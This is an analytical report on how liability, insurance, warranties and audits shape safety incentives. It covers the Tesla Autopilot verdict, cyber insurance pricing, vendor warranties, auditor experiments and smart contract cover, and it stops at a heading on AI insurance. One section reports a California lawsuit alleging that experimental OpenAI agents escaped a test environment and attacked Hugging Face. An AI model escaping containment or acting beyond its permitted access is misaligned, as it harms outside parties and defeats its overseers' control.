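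*The T.J. Hooper* weakens the argument from custom, because the court held tug owners liable for lacking radios even though only one tug line supplied them. Tesla answered that the Cadillac needed restrictions other cars didn't because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. The argument about braking is stronger, because a jury shouldn't find a design defective for lacking something no manufacturer could supply. But it doesn't answer the complaint that Autopilot was available on that road at all, which Tesla could have changed with existing technology.

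Causation was probably Tesla's best argument. The plaintiffs' own experts agreed that switching Autopilot off wouldn't have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he could have dropped his phone in any car. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had made him complacent. McGee testified that he thought it would brake for a parked car, but he also accepted that watching for the stop sign was his job. Nobody can know whether he would have reached for the phone if the car hadn't been steering. By giving Tesla a third of the blame, the jury in effect treated his inattention as partly a result of the design.

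In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla's appeal argue that the verdict punishes the company for adding one safety technology without adding several more, and will discourage manufacturers from adding any. An association whose members write nearly 63% of US property and casualty insurance joined the brief. Insurers can price higher liability if they can predict it, so they presumably object to the unpredictability as much as the cost. The worry about innovation is reasonable, but the plaintiffs' cheapest remedy was to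 switch a feature off where Tesla had told people in the manual not to use it.

According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Florida's attorney general, with those of Alabama and Georgia, has also asked the court to reverse the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. That cut would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million. Florida doesn't generally allow a company to insure against punitive damages for its own misconduct, so if the punitive award stands, Tesla will have to pay most of the judgment itself, whatever insurance it has.

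### California's suit over an isolated test that wasn't

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over AI systems that hadn't been sold to anyone. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test's safety depended on the assumption that the agents couldn't reach the outside world.

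The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. It says that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes some safeguards from models while it trains and experiments with them, which makes the isolation of the test more important. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint's opening pages don't date those incidents, and only the ones before July would show that OpenAI had reason to doubt the isolation.

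No court has ruled on these allegations. Johnson (2026) also reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation.

Bonta's complaint relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law rather than product liability. A product liability claim would have fitted badly because nobody had bought the experimental models and the state isn't seeking compensation for an injured customer. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices, and the state says that OpenAI misled the public by describing its tests as secure and closely monitored. Public nuisance law covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the public's rights or safety. The state wants civil penalties and court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices.

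Foreseeability is still central to the case. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew that the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment. According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That could be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but as a legal defence it resembles the tug owner's argument about radios. It is also harder to argue that nobody could have expected the problem if every major lab had identified it.

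Public nuisance claims have led to large liabilities in California before. In 2017 a state appeal court largely upheld a ruling that ConAgra and two other companies had to pay to remove lead paint from homes, because they or their predecessors had promoted it knowing it was dangerous. ConAgra settled for about $102 million and asked its insurers to pay. In 2022 another California appeal court held that the insurers didn't have to, because state law bars them from covering a policyholder's wilful acts, and ConAgra's predecessor had known that the paint would harm children.

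Bonta's complaint uses the word "knowingly" to describe how OpenAI developed its models. If the state proves that OpenAI knew its agents would probably escape and do damage, OpenAI's insurers could use the same argument to avoid paying. An injured company that wanted an insurer to pay might therefore prefer to allege only carelessness. California has less to lose by alleging knowledge because it is mainly asking for penalties and court orders.

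## How closely cyber insurance premiums follow security

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm, but insurance passes much of the cost to the insurer. The company keeps that reason only if the insurer charges more for worse protection. Cyber insurance, sold since the late 1990s, is the longest test of whether insurers do this for software. In 2001 the security expert Bruce Schneier predicted that insurers would give discounts for safer systems and would recognise sellers of "snake-oil". Woods and Moore, in *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, compared that prediction with the next two decades of evidence and were mostly disappointed.

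### What insurers told their regulators

Licensed US insurers must file their policies, application forms and pricing formulas with state regulators. For *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies*, Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues (2019) collected 235 sets of these filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dated 2007 to 2017. Woods and Moore cite the study's finding that 45% of the pricing formulas didn't include security as a factor. The number of formulas behind that percentage is unclear, because many filings had no formula and Romanosky's slides from two talks list different counts, 96 and 42.

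Some insurers admitted how little they knew. One told regulators that a lack of data had limited its usual actuarial methods, which Romanosky and colleagues took to mean "We don't know." Another set its rates by studying its main competitors. Others used figures from older products, such as professional liability insurance.

The simplest formula was a flat rate for small businesses. One insurer put the annual chance of a computer attack at 0.20% and the average cost at $49,800, for an expected loss of $99.60. It divided this by 0.65 to add a 35% profit load, and charged $153. Every customer paid the same price, so none could earn a discount for better security.

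More complex formulas started from a base rate for the company's size and multiplied it by factors for the coverage limit, the industry and, in some cases, security. Suppose a healthcare company with $200 million in assets wants $5 million of cover. The factors below come from tables in the researchers' slides, possibly from more than one insurer, so the result is only an illustration.

| Step | Factor | Premium so far |
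|---|---|---|
| Base rate for the company's size | | $7,000 |
| $5 million limit | 2.987 | $20,909 |
| Healthcare | 1.20 | $25,091 |
| *Then either:* strong security answers | 0.80 | $20,073 |
| *or:* weak security answers | 1.20 | $30,109 |

The company with strong answers pays a third less than the one with weak answers. But the answers show only whether the company has a written security policy, and whether it reviews the policy every year and keeps it up to date. The underwriter could choose any factor from 0.80 to 0.90 for two good answers, and any factor from 1.10 to 1.20 for none. With factors of 0.90 and 1.10, the difference between the two premiums falls from about $10,000 to about $5,000.

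Some formulas could include several security factors. One from California had separate factors for security infrastructure, governance and compliance, and payment card controls. If each could range from 0.80 to 1.20, a company with the best score on all three would pay less than a third as much as one with the worst. Formulas like this could have let some insurers charge much less for good security.

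### What underwriters did in practice

In the doctoral thesis *The Economics of Cyber Risk Transfer*, Woods (2019) studied 26 US filings and gathered questionnaires and interviews from nine UK insurers. One filing had ten security questions worth about 5% each, and a company needed good answers to all ten for the full 25% discount. The same filing also gave 25% off for having a chief information officer. Romanosky and colleagues put typical premiums at $10,000 to $25,000, so that discount would save at most $6,250 a year, far less than an executive's salary.

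Company size and the date of purchase affected premiums much more than security did. Some insurers charged the largest companies 100 times as much as the smallest. One insurer cut its price for the same cover by more than 40% after nine years, a larger saving than a customer could get by answering ten security questions well.

Of the nine UK insurers, eight regularly used application forms and seven regularly telephoned the applicant's IT staff, but only one regularly carried out audits on site. Underwriters told Woods that many technical controls wouldn't necessarily affect the price, though they might affect whether the insurer offered cover. Five of the nine cared about "security culture", which they judged mainly from phone calls. This may be sensible, but a company can't easily predict the return on investing in a good impression.

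Both kinds of evidence point to small discounts based on an overall impression of the applicant, although nine insurers is a small sample and the filings came from a different country. *Insurance vs Digital Harm*, by Jain, Hrle and Woods, examined 50 home and cyber policies for individuals in the US and UK and found no sign of discounts for antivirus software or multifactor authentication. The median cyber policy cost $99 a year, so an insurer that gave 10% off would have less than $10 to spend on checking that each customer qualified.

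### Why the discounts stayed small

Woods and Moore put much of the blame on how insurers sell cover. Most companies buy through a broker, and brokers tend to direct them to the insurer with the easiest application. An underwriter who asks harder questions may lose the business to one who doesn't. One underwriter told Woods that people avoid asking because they're "desperate to get the revenue in". Brokers also usually earn a percentage of the premium, so they gain more by negotiating broader cover with fewer security duties than a lower price. If insurers agreed on minimum standards, they could stop competing to ask less of customers, but Woods and Moore think such an agreement would probably break competition law.

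Underwriters also had little evidence to price from. Security vendors hadn't managed to show that their products reduce losses, as makers of fire doors can. Even large attacks had little effect on underwriting at first. In a 2017 survey of 395 insurance professionals, only 15% thought events such as the WannaCry ransomware attack had affected underwriting moderately or significantly, and 45% reported no effect.

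Woods and Moore also doubt that discounts would change much behaviour, because most security controls cost far more than they save in premiums. They compare discounts for existing controls to a cinema's student discounts, which hardly encourage anyone to go to university. They add that a rational company would already have any control that was worth its cost, because insurance covers only part of its losses.

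A fair premium discount for better security mostly restores an incentive that the insurance itself took away. Trout and colleagues report that insurance covers only 28% of the losses in the average breach at an insured business. Suppose a control costs $9,000 a year and prevents $10,000 in expected losses. An uninsured company should buy it. If an insurer covers 28% of the losses, the control saves the company only $7,200, which is less than it costs. The insurer saves the other $2,800, and if it passes all of that on as a discount, the control is worth buying again. The discount can do more only if the control also protects the insurer's other customers, for instance by stopping an attack from spreading to them. Economists have written a lot about this possibility, but none of the underwriters in the interviews mentioned it.

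### Minimum requirements after 2020

After the surge in ransomware claims in 2020 and 2021, insurers raised premiums sharply and became much stricter. They came to agree on minimum security controls, such as the multi-factor authentication that Travelers required of International Control Services. Trout and colleagues describe these agreed minimums as one of the market's main improvements.

A minimum security requirement can be a much stronger incentive than a discount. A company that would ignore $1,000 off its premium may act quickly to avoid losing its cover, especially if its customers or lenders require it to be insured. Discounts can therefore understate how much insurers reward security. If every insurer refused companies without MFA, premiums would show no discount for it, even though many companies had adopted it to get insured. The filings that Romanosky and colleagues studied end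 in 2017, so they can't show how common such requirements have become since then.

Trout and colleagues argue that reinsurers and industry bodies should have pushed for minimum security controls earlier, which might have reduced the surge in ransomware. This is plausible, but it assumes that underwriters would have chosen the right controls before the claims came in.

Competition has since weakened insurers' bargaining position. US cyber insurers' *loss ratio*, the share of premiums that goes on claims, reached 53% in 2025. According to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026), this was the highest since the ransomware surge, and prices were still falling. Total premiums rose from $7.1 billion to $7.5 billion, but largely because one insurer moved existing business into a US company. S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* says rates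 are falling more slowly, but warns that competition could still leave cover underpriced.

Low prices recreate the conditions in which underwriters used to avoid awkward questions, though they don't prove that insurers have relaxed their requirements. A discount is also worth less when the premium is smaller.

### Paying for a control, or for evidence that it works

Most of the discounts in the filings reward a company for having a control. An insurer could also reward evidence that the control works, which would be more useful but costs more to get. For example, an insurer can ask whether a company backs up its data every week, but to find out whether the backups work, somebody has to restore a system from one.

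Woods sorted the questions on eleven application forms by subject. Of the 114 questions about day-to-day security operations, 34 concerned logging and monitoring, 22 concerned malware and 16 concerned backups. Only five concerned auditing, such as whether the company periodically tested its controls. An insurer can't learn from a "yes" to that question whether the controls passed.

The difference can be worth a lot of money. Suppose the expected ransomware loss is $10,000 a year for a company whose backups work and $40,000 for one whose backups don't. If only 60% of the companies that answer "yes" have backups that work, their average expected loss is $22,000. The insurer can afford to take $18,000 off the $40,000 figure for a "yes", but $30,000 for a successful restoration test. A company with good backups should therefore be willing to pay up to $12,000 a year for a test that the insurer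 trusts. (Whether vendor warranties or paid audits could supply such evidence is a separate question.)

Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers routinely offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, including multi-factor authentication and robust backups. They cite two papers from 2019, including the study by Romanosky and colleagues, and an insurer's blog post. The figure is therefore weak evidence of what insurers offer in 2026. It is also a maximum, so the average customer presumably gets less.

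Nuclear insurers have long varied their premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering safety reports about the plant, so their discounts come closer to paying for evidence. The insurers also seem to have understood the risk well. In the 1970s they estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. Trout and colleagues cite a later study that found the insurers' estimate was within the right order of magnitude.

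Anaesthesia is another encouraging precedent. The anaesthetists' professional society and malpractice insurers pooled confidential claims to find out what was harming patients, then used the results to develop safer practices. Doctors who adopted these practices got 15% to 25% off their premiums. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better equipment and training probably helped too, but many people in the field give the claims project much of the credit.

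Cyber insurers would find it hard to copy either example. A nuclear plant's premium can pay for a visit from engineers, but a visit could use up an entire $15,000 cyber premium. Attackers also adapt to new defences, whereas the causes of anaesthesia accidents stay the same when a new monitor is introduced. NAIC (2025), the US insurance regulators' association, reports a 442% rise in phone scams in 2024 and a surge in criminals who trick IT help desks. Such tricks make a truthful "yes" about MFA even weaker evidence of security.

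Automated scans are a cheaper way to get evidence. An insurer can check a company's internet-facing systems for out-of-date software instead of asking whether the company installs security updates. Tom Draper of Coalition, an underwriting agency, told S&P Global that insurers need to scan when choosing customers because attackers are using advanced scanning too. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that better selection could cut cyber insurers' loss ratios by 16%. But a scan from outside can't show whether backups work or staff follow the rules. Woods and Moore worry that companies will learn to improve their scan scores and neglect protections that a scanner can't detect.

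### Do the best insurers prevent attacks?

Cyber insurers also offer training, security advice and help after an attack, and some scholars describe them as private regulators of security. The legal scholar Shauhin Talesh studied these services through interviews, observation and the industry's own documents, and concluded that the services are largely symbolic, making insurers and their customers look responsible but failing to curb breaches. Such research can show how insurers sell the services and what customers think of them, but not how many breaches would have happened without them.

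FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, agrees that cyber insurance isn't improving security behaviour. It argued this to the US Treasury while asking for a government reinsurance programme. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry research body, is more hopeful, because insurers could help fix the basic flaws, such as weak passwords, that cause many incidents. But it cites estimates that only about 10% of small and medium-sized businesses worldwide have cyber insurance, so insurers' advice wouldn't reach most of them.

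Trout and colleagues make the strongest case that insurers help prevent losses. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance and certification for AI agents and so has an interest in the answer. Among the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups, they compared the five with the lowest loss ratios to the five with the highest. The gap between the two averages was 53 percentage points in 2019 and grew to 74 points in 2020, as ransomware spread. They conclude that accurate pricing alone can't explain the gap, and that insurers are reducing claims by selecting customers carefully, requiring security controls and giving customers advice.

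Luck could explain much of the gap in loss ratios, because the comparison ranked insurers by the same loss ratios it then compared. Suppose 20 equally good insurers each collect $100 million in premiums and expect 60 claims, with a mean claim size of $1 million and a standard deviation of $2 million. In a typical year, chance alone would make the average loss ratio of the luckiest five about 42 percentage points lower than that of the unluckiest five. Premiums of $100 million per insurer are realistic for that period, since Romanosky and colleagues put the whole US market at about $2 billion a year. With three times the premiums and claims per insurer, the gap from luck would shrink to about 24 points.

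The gap's growth in 2020 isn't much better evidence. If claims had risen 40% at every insurer while premiums stayed the same, a 53-point gap would have grown to 74 points without any change in who was good at preventing attacks.

Loss ratios also depend on prices. If an insurer halves its customers' losses and then halves their premiums, its loss ratio stays the same. Raising premiums lowers the ratio even if losses don't change. Trout and colleagues attribute the later narrowing of the gap to higher premiums.

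Selection is harder to tell apart from prevention. An insurer that accepts only well-protected companies will have fewer claims, but the companies it rejects may buy cover elsewhere and get attacked just as often. Selection does prevent attacks, though, if some of those companies fix their security to be accepted. Trout and colleagues also cite a survey of German businesses in which losses at insured companies rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. However, companies that buy insurance may be more careful to begin with, and the figures come from a report by the insurer Allianz.

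The gap in loss ratios could therefore reflect prevention, but doesn't prove it. A better test would rank insurers on one year's results and see whether the same ones did well the next year. This would help rule out luck, but not high prices or customer selection. To isolate the effect of prevention, researchers could introduce a prevention service to a randomly chosen group of customers before the rest, and compare how often each group was attacked.

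Such a trial would have to be very large because recorded incidents are rare. Woods notes that in most industries fewer than 0.3% of companies had one in a year, and calculates that, at that rate, a trial of a product that halves the number of attacks would need more than 8,600 companies. Even that figure looks low, since a conventional design with an 80% chance of detecting the effect would need about 31,000.

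Insurers could learn more cheaply from records they already have. Romanosky (2022) told a US government audience that insurers didn't know which controls reduce risk most, and proposed matching answers on application forms with later claims. Several major insurers set up a company, CyberAcuView, in 2021 to pool and analyse their data. With enough policies, the pooled data could show, for instance, whether companies that said they had MFA made fewer claims than similar companies that didn't. Insurers would also need recorded test results to find out whether the MFA worked.

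## Whether warranties and paid audits separate good assurance from bad

An insurer that can't afford to test a company's backups has to rely on someone else's assurance that they work. The backup software's vendor could promise to pay if the backups fail, or the company could hire an auditor. The vendor and the auditor probably know more than the insurer about whether the backups work, but both may earn more by making them look good. A warranty or an audit report is therefore useful only if it is hard to get one for a bad product.

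### When a warranty tells buyers something

Suppose two vendors sell software meant to stop ransomware. Each year the software fails to stop an attack on 1% of the good vendor's customers and 5% of the bad vendor's, but buyers can't tell which vendor is which. A warranty that paid $100,000 for each failure would cost the good vendor $1,000 a year per customer and the bad vendor $5,000. If buyers take the warranty as a sign of quality, and it earns a vendor an extra $3,000 a year per customer, the good vendor gains $2,000 by offering it and the bad vendor would lose $2,000. Only the good vendor therefore offers the warranty, which makes it a reliable sign of quality, or what economists call a signal.

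A warranty separates good vendors from bad only if the extra earnings from offering it are more than the good vendor's cost and less than the bad vendor's. Narrow conditions reduce both costs. If the terms let a vendor refuse nine claims out of ten, the warranty costs the good vendor $100 per customer and the bad vendor $500, so both will offer it to earn the extra $3,000. More than 60% of failures would have to qualify for payment to deter the bad vendor. A narrow warranty could still separate the two if buyers would pay only $300 extra for it, but the good vendor would then earn little from being good.

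Exclusions can remove the difference in cost altogether. If the bad product's extra failures all involve stolen passwords, and the terms exclude those failures, both vendors expect to pay the same amount. Raising the limit to $1 million wouldn't help buyers tell the products apart.

Insurance can have a similar effect. If an insurer covered both vendors' warranties and couldn't tell which product was better, it might charge each vendor about $3,000 per customer, and the bad vendor would no longer lose money by offering a warranty. Buyers would learn only that an insurer had accepted the vendor, which is useful to know if the insurer examined the product first.

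### What security vendors have promised

In *Cyber warranties*, Woods and Moore examined the terms of 15 warranties on security products. In ten of them, the vendor promised only to repair or replace defective hardware or software. The other five covered some of the customer's costs after an attack, with limits from $10,000 to $5 million. None covered regulators' fines or compensation the customer owed to other people.

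The exclusions varied a lot. A backup provider wouldn't pay for breaches caused by weak or stolen login details. A firm that reviewed source code would pay only if the attackers used a publicly known vulnerability, which is fairly reasonable, since its reviewers could at least have looked for those. But a monitoring firm would pay only for attacks by "advanced persistent threats", skilled and patient attackers who often work for governments. Woods and Moore found this strange, because cruder attacks are presumably easier to detect. The restriction also excludes the failures that would best distinguish a bad monitoring product from a good one.

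Researchers concluded that these warranties transferred too little risk to fix the market, but weren't just marketing, because their terms show buyers what a product can't do. For example, a buyer who reads the code reviewer's warranty learns not to expect protection against unknown vulnerabilities.

*Lemons and Liability* (Woods, 2023) tested whether better vendors offer warranties. The study counted 14 warranties that vendors had announced since 2014, and collected 13,600 customer ratings of 31 products that protect individual computers. The five products with warranties averaged 4.81 stars out of 5, compared with 4.46 for the others. The theory predicts a gap in this direction, but the evidence is weak. Ratings also reflect factors such as customer service, as Woods points out, and customers can't easily judge how well a product stops attacks, even after they install it. The gap was statistically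 significant because there were thousands of ratings, but the comparison is between only five products with warranties and 26 without.

By 2024, Woods and Wolff had found 21 vendors offering warranties, often with lower limits than their announcements suggested. The backup company Rubrik announced a $5 million warranty, but that limit applied only to customers who stored 5 petabytes of data with it. For those with 500 terabytes or less, the limit was $250,000.

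### One warranty, clause by clause

The security company Sophos offers a warranty of up to $1 million a year to customers of a service that monitors their computers for attacks and responds to them. Under its *Breach Protection Warranty for MDR Complete*, Sophos pays only if ransomware from outside encrypts a material part of the customer's data, the attack hits a "Healthy Environment", and the data cannot be recovered.

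An environment counts as healthy if it runs a supported operating system, had no known malware just before the attack, and scores 100 on Sophos's Account Health Check. A customer who scores 99 gets nothing, even if the missing point was unrelated to the attack, unless Sophos had advised in writing the setting that lost the point. This is like the strict version of the forklift policy, in which a dark aisle in March defeated a claim for an accident in June. But customers can at least monitor whether they meet Sophos's condition.

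The clause on software updates is closer to the causal version, because Sophos can refuse to pay if its investigation finds that the attack happened because the customer installed a fix late. The deadline is seven days for the most serious vulnerabilities and 30 or 90 for the rest.

Sophos requires customers to back up their data in line with industry best practice, but won't pay if they can restore most of it from a backup. A claim can therefore succeed only if the customer kept proper backups and those backups failed.

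Sophos also excludes attacks that arise from the negligence of the customer's staff or contractors, which might include carelessly opening an infected attachment. Customers have to show that they met all their obligations, whereas an insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies. Sophos excludes large-scale software failures and failures of its own infrastructure too. These exclusions protect Sophos from accumulation risk, but customers can't check its infrastructure.

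Sophos's warranty pays at most $1,000 for each computer breached. If a company has 200 computers and ransomware encrypts 40 of them, it can get at most $40,000, and it would need 1,000 breached computers to reach the $1 million limit. Sophos pays no more than $100,000 towards a ransom and nothing for lost business or restoring data. The warranty is the customer's only remedy for the attack, and Sophos can change or cancel it at any time.

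Many of these terms are reasonable, since no vendor could afford, for example, to pay customers who switch its product off. But a bad vendor could afford to offer the same terms. If one failure in ten qualified for payment and the average payment was $40,000, the good vendor in the earlier example would expect to pay $40 a year for this 200-computer customer and the bad vendor $200, a difference of 80 cents per computer per year.

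### Four years without a paid claim

In 2018 the security company CrowdStrike announced a warranty of up to $1 million, at no extra charge and with what it called "no hidden caveats". Its chief executive, George Kurtz, said in 2022 that it had not paid any claims. Coalition's *The Unrealized Vision of Cyber Warranties* calls this proof that such warranties are largely marketing, but Coalition sells cyber insurance, which competes with them. CrowdStrike may equally have paid no claims because its product stopped every attack it was supposed to stop.

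The absence of paid claims doesn't show whether CrowdStrike's product works or the warranty's terms exclude most claims. Coalition reports that 6.6% of large businesses made a cyber insurance claim in 2023. Suppose 500 such businesses held the warranty for four years, and one incident in ten was of a kind the product should stop. At that rate, they would have had about 13 of these incidents without the product. The chance of no paid claims would be about 27% whether the product stopped 90% of them and CrowdStrike paid for the rest, or the product stopped none and the terms excluded 90% of claims.

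To choose between these explanations, a buyer would need to know how many covered customers suffered a breach, how many claimed, and why CrowdStrike rejected claims. CrowdStrike's *Falcon Complete Warranty* (2021) requires customers to prove their expenses and let the company inspect the related records for up to three years after the warranty ends, but this is a normal precaution against fraud and doesn't show which explanation is right. Woods and Wolff mention a salesperson at another, unnamed vendor who boasted that the company had never paid a warranty claim. They thought it implausible, given the vendor's size, that none of its customers had suffered an incident.

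Coalition also found that four of the six warranties announced before 2020 seem to have disappeared. At the 6.6% annual claim rate, a large business makes a claim about once every 15 years, so a vendor can get several years of good publicity from a warranty and withdraw it before most customers need it.

### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

An auditor doesn't usually pay when a product fails, but may lose a client by reporting a problem. Vale, for example, changed certifiers when one refused to approve its dam. The best evidence on whether different incentives would help is a two-year experiment on factory pollution in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

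Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. The factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but doing one properly cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. At that price, some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

The researchers randomly chose about half of 473 factories for a new system, and left the rest as they were. Under the new system:

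- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

The researchers also repeated some readings from the old system to see how honest its auditors were. For one air pollutant, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit, but the repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. Auditors reported 73% of their readings as just under the limit, while only 19% of the repeat readings fell there. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

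The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest firms.

The factories also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cleaner waste water at the dirtiest plants. Capping a few extreme readings shrinks the fall to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above it. It did use those penalties, and about 10% of the factories had their water or electricity cut off in the year before the experiment. More honest audits might have achieved little if nobody had acted on them.

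Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. But Duflo and colleagues argue that some of the changes would do little alone. For instance, if factories could still choose their auditors, an auditor would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with occasional rechecks.

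### Certificates that attracted the wrong websites

A lenient certificate can be worse than uninformative if bad firms want it more than good ones do. In the early 2000s, many websites paid a company called TRUSTe to certify their privacy practices and displayed its seal. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared TRUSTe's 2006 membership list with automated tests of about half a million popular websites for problems such as spam, spyware and scams. The tests rated 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

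Edelman uses Bayes' rule to show that a certificate should raise a buyer's trust only if good sites are more likely to hold it than bad ones. About 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones did. A visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site less after seeing the seal.

TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Neither claim contradicts Edelman, because the sites that passed could still be worse than the many that never applied. A better objection is that TRUSTe certified only privacy practices, while the tests measured something broader. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman, who was on the advisory board of the company that ran the tests, answers that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good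 behaviour.

BBBOnLine evaluated applicants for its seal in more detail than its rival TRUSTe. Only three of the 287 BBBOnLine sites in the sample, or 1%, were untrustworthy. This was a lower share than TRUSTe's, but three sites are too few to rule out chance. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and later stopped accepting new ones, while TRUSTe's easier seal survived. Edelman suggests that a worthless certificate can stay profitable if some users are naive or still judge it by the well-behaved sites that joined first.

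### Does better assurance make smart contract cover cheaper?

A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out automatically. A bug can let a thief take the money, so developers often pay for audits, and firms such as Runtime Verification also sell formal proofs. If insurers rewarded proofs anywhere, they would likely do so when covering smart contracts.

Nexus Mutual, whose members share the risk of such losses, publishes its pricing rules. It isn't a regulated insurer, and according to its *DeFi Insurance*, it pays claims at its discretion. Its advisory board sets an initial price for each product. The price then falls towards a target chosen by the members who run its pools of capital, and rises again when somebody buys cover. The pricing formula has no input for audits or proofs, so they can affect the price only by influencing the people who set it.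 Since January 2025 each product has also had a minimum price (Nexus Mutual's *Audits and Security*), which limits how far any evidence could lower the price.

An earlier proposal on its forum, *Smart contract cover pricing algorithm*, would have based the price entirely on how many tokens members staked on a contract. Cover would have cost 1.3% a year for contracts with many tokens staked, and perhaps 25% for those with none. Members could lose their tokens if there was a claim, so they would have had good reason to read the audits. But an outsider couldn't have worked out how much a good audit lowered the price.

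Sherlock, which audits smart contracts and sells cover for the code it has audited, ties the cover more directly to the audit. It sets the coverage limit from its audit score and its review of the developers' fixes. An undated spreadsheet that appears to be Sherlock's fundraising model lists average premiums of 1.5% to 4% a year, depending on what Sherlock's analysis finds, though customers may not pay those rates today. If Sherlock misses a critical bug, it may have to pay for the loss, so giving every customer a good score would be expensive. This arrangement fits the signalling argument better than most cyber warranties do, but Sherlock advertises cover of only up to $500,000.

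None of these documents shows a discount for a formal proof. The people who set prices may consider proofs privately, but a developer can't tell from the published rules whether paying for one would lower its premium.

Nexus Mutual's payouts suggest one reason proofs might not earn much. In October 2026 it approved two claims totalling $6.1 million because a token had lost its intended value of one dollar (Nexus Mutual, *Claims paid*). Even a correct program might not prevent that. Nexus Mutual also paid $5.08 million after thieves exploited faulty code in the TribeDAO and Rari Capital contracts (Nexus Mutual), and the data company Dune notes that the flaw behind the Balancer hack had survived years of use and several audits. A proof might have caught bugs like these if somebody had specified the right property.

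Those two claims in October came to more than the $5.7 million in fees that Nexus Mutual earned in 2025, when it paid out about $370,000. Nexus Mutual publishes its claims one by one, including those it refuses, such as a $5,142 claim it denied in August 2026. CrowdStrike's announcement included no comparable record of claims.

### How much an assurance should change a buyer's mind

Suppose the warehouse company thinks there is a 50% chance that a vendor's safety case for its forklifts is sound. The vendor has hired a reviewer who approves 95% of sound safety cases but also 80% of unsound ones. By Bayes' rule, the reviewer's approval should raise the company's confidence only to 54%. If the reviewer approved only 16% of unsound cases, approval should raise that confidence to 86%. Going from 80% to 16% would cut wrong approvals by 80%, about the same as the cut in false reports of compliance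 in the Gujarat experiment.

The company should therefore ask how often the reviewer rejects vendors, who chose the reviewer, whether anyone independent repeats part of the work, and what the reviewer would lose by wrongly approving a product. A long report with impressive mathematics is less informative if the reviewer would have written a similar one for a bad product.

Rechecking works best when somebody can repeat the measurement. Engineers can test whether a forklift stops within two metres on the company's own floor, just as they could return to a factory in Gujarat and measure its smoke again. They can't do the same for a claim that the forklifts will kill someone less than once in a million hours.

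A warranty could help with claims like that, provided it covers the accidents the company is worried about and the vendor can still pay when they happen. But a bad vendor that expects one accident in twenty years can sell forklifts profitably for a long time before it has to pay out. For rare accidents, the company would probably learn more by paying an independent auditor to check the assumptions behind the claim, such as how often the floor is wet and whether the sensors work in poor light.

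## What AI insurance covers and how it is priced

A company that can't get a useful warranty for its AI system may hope that its ordinary liability insurance will pay if the system causes harm. Until recently that was often reasonable, because most policies neither explicitly covered nor excluded AI. Trout and colleagues think this *silent cover* still accounts for most of insurers' exposure to AI agents. It is bad for both sides, because the insurer hasn't charged for the risk and the policyholder can't tell whether the insurer will pay.

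During 2026, many US insurers have prepared to exclude AI losses from their policies, while a few specialist firms sell *affirmative cover*, which names the AI losses it pays for. Some British insurers are instead adding affirmative wording to their main commercial policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

### The new exclusions

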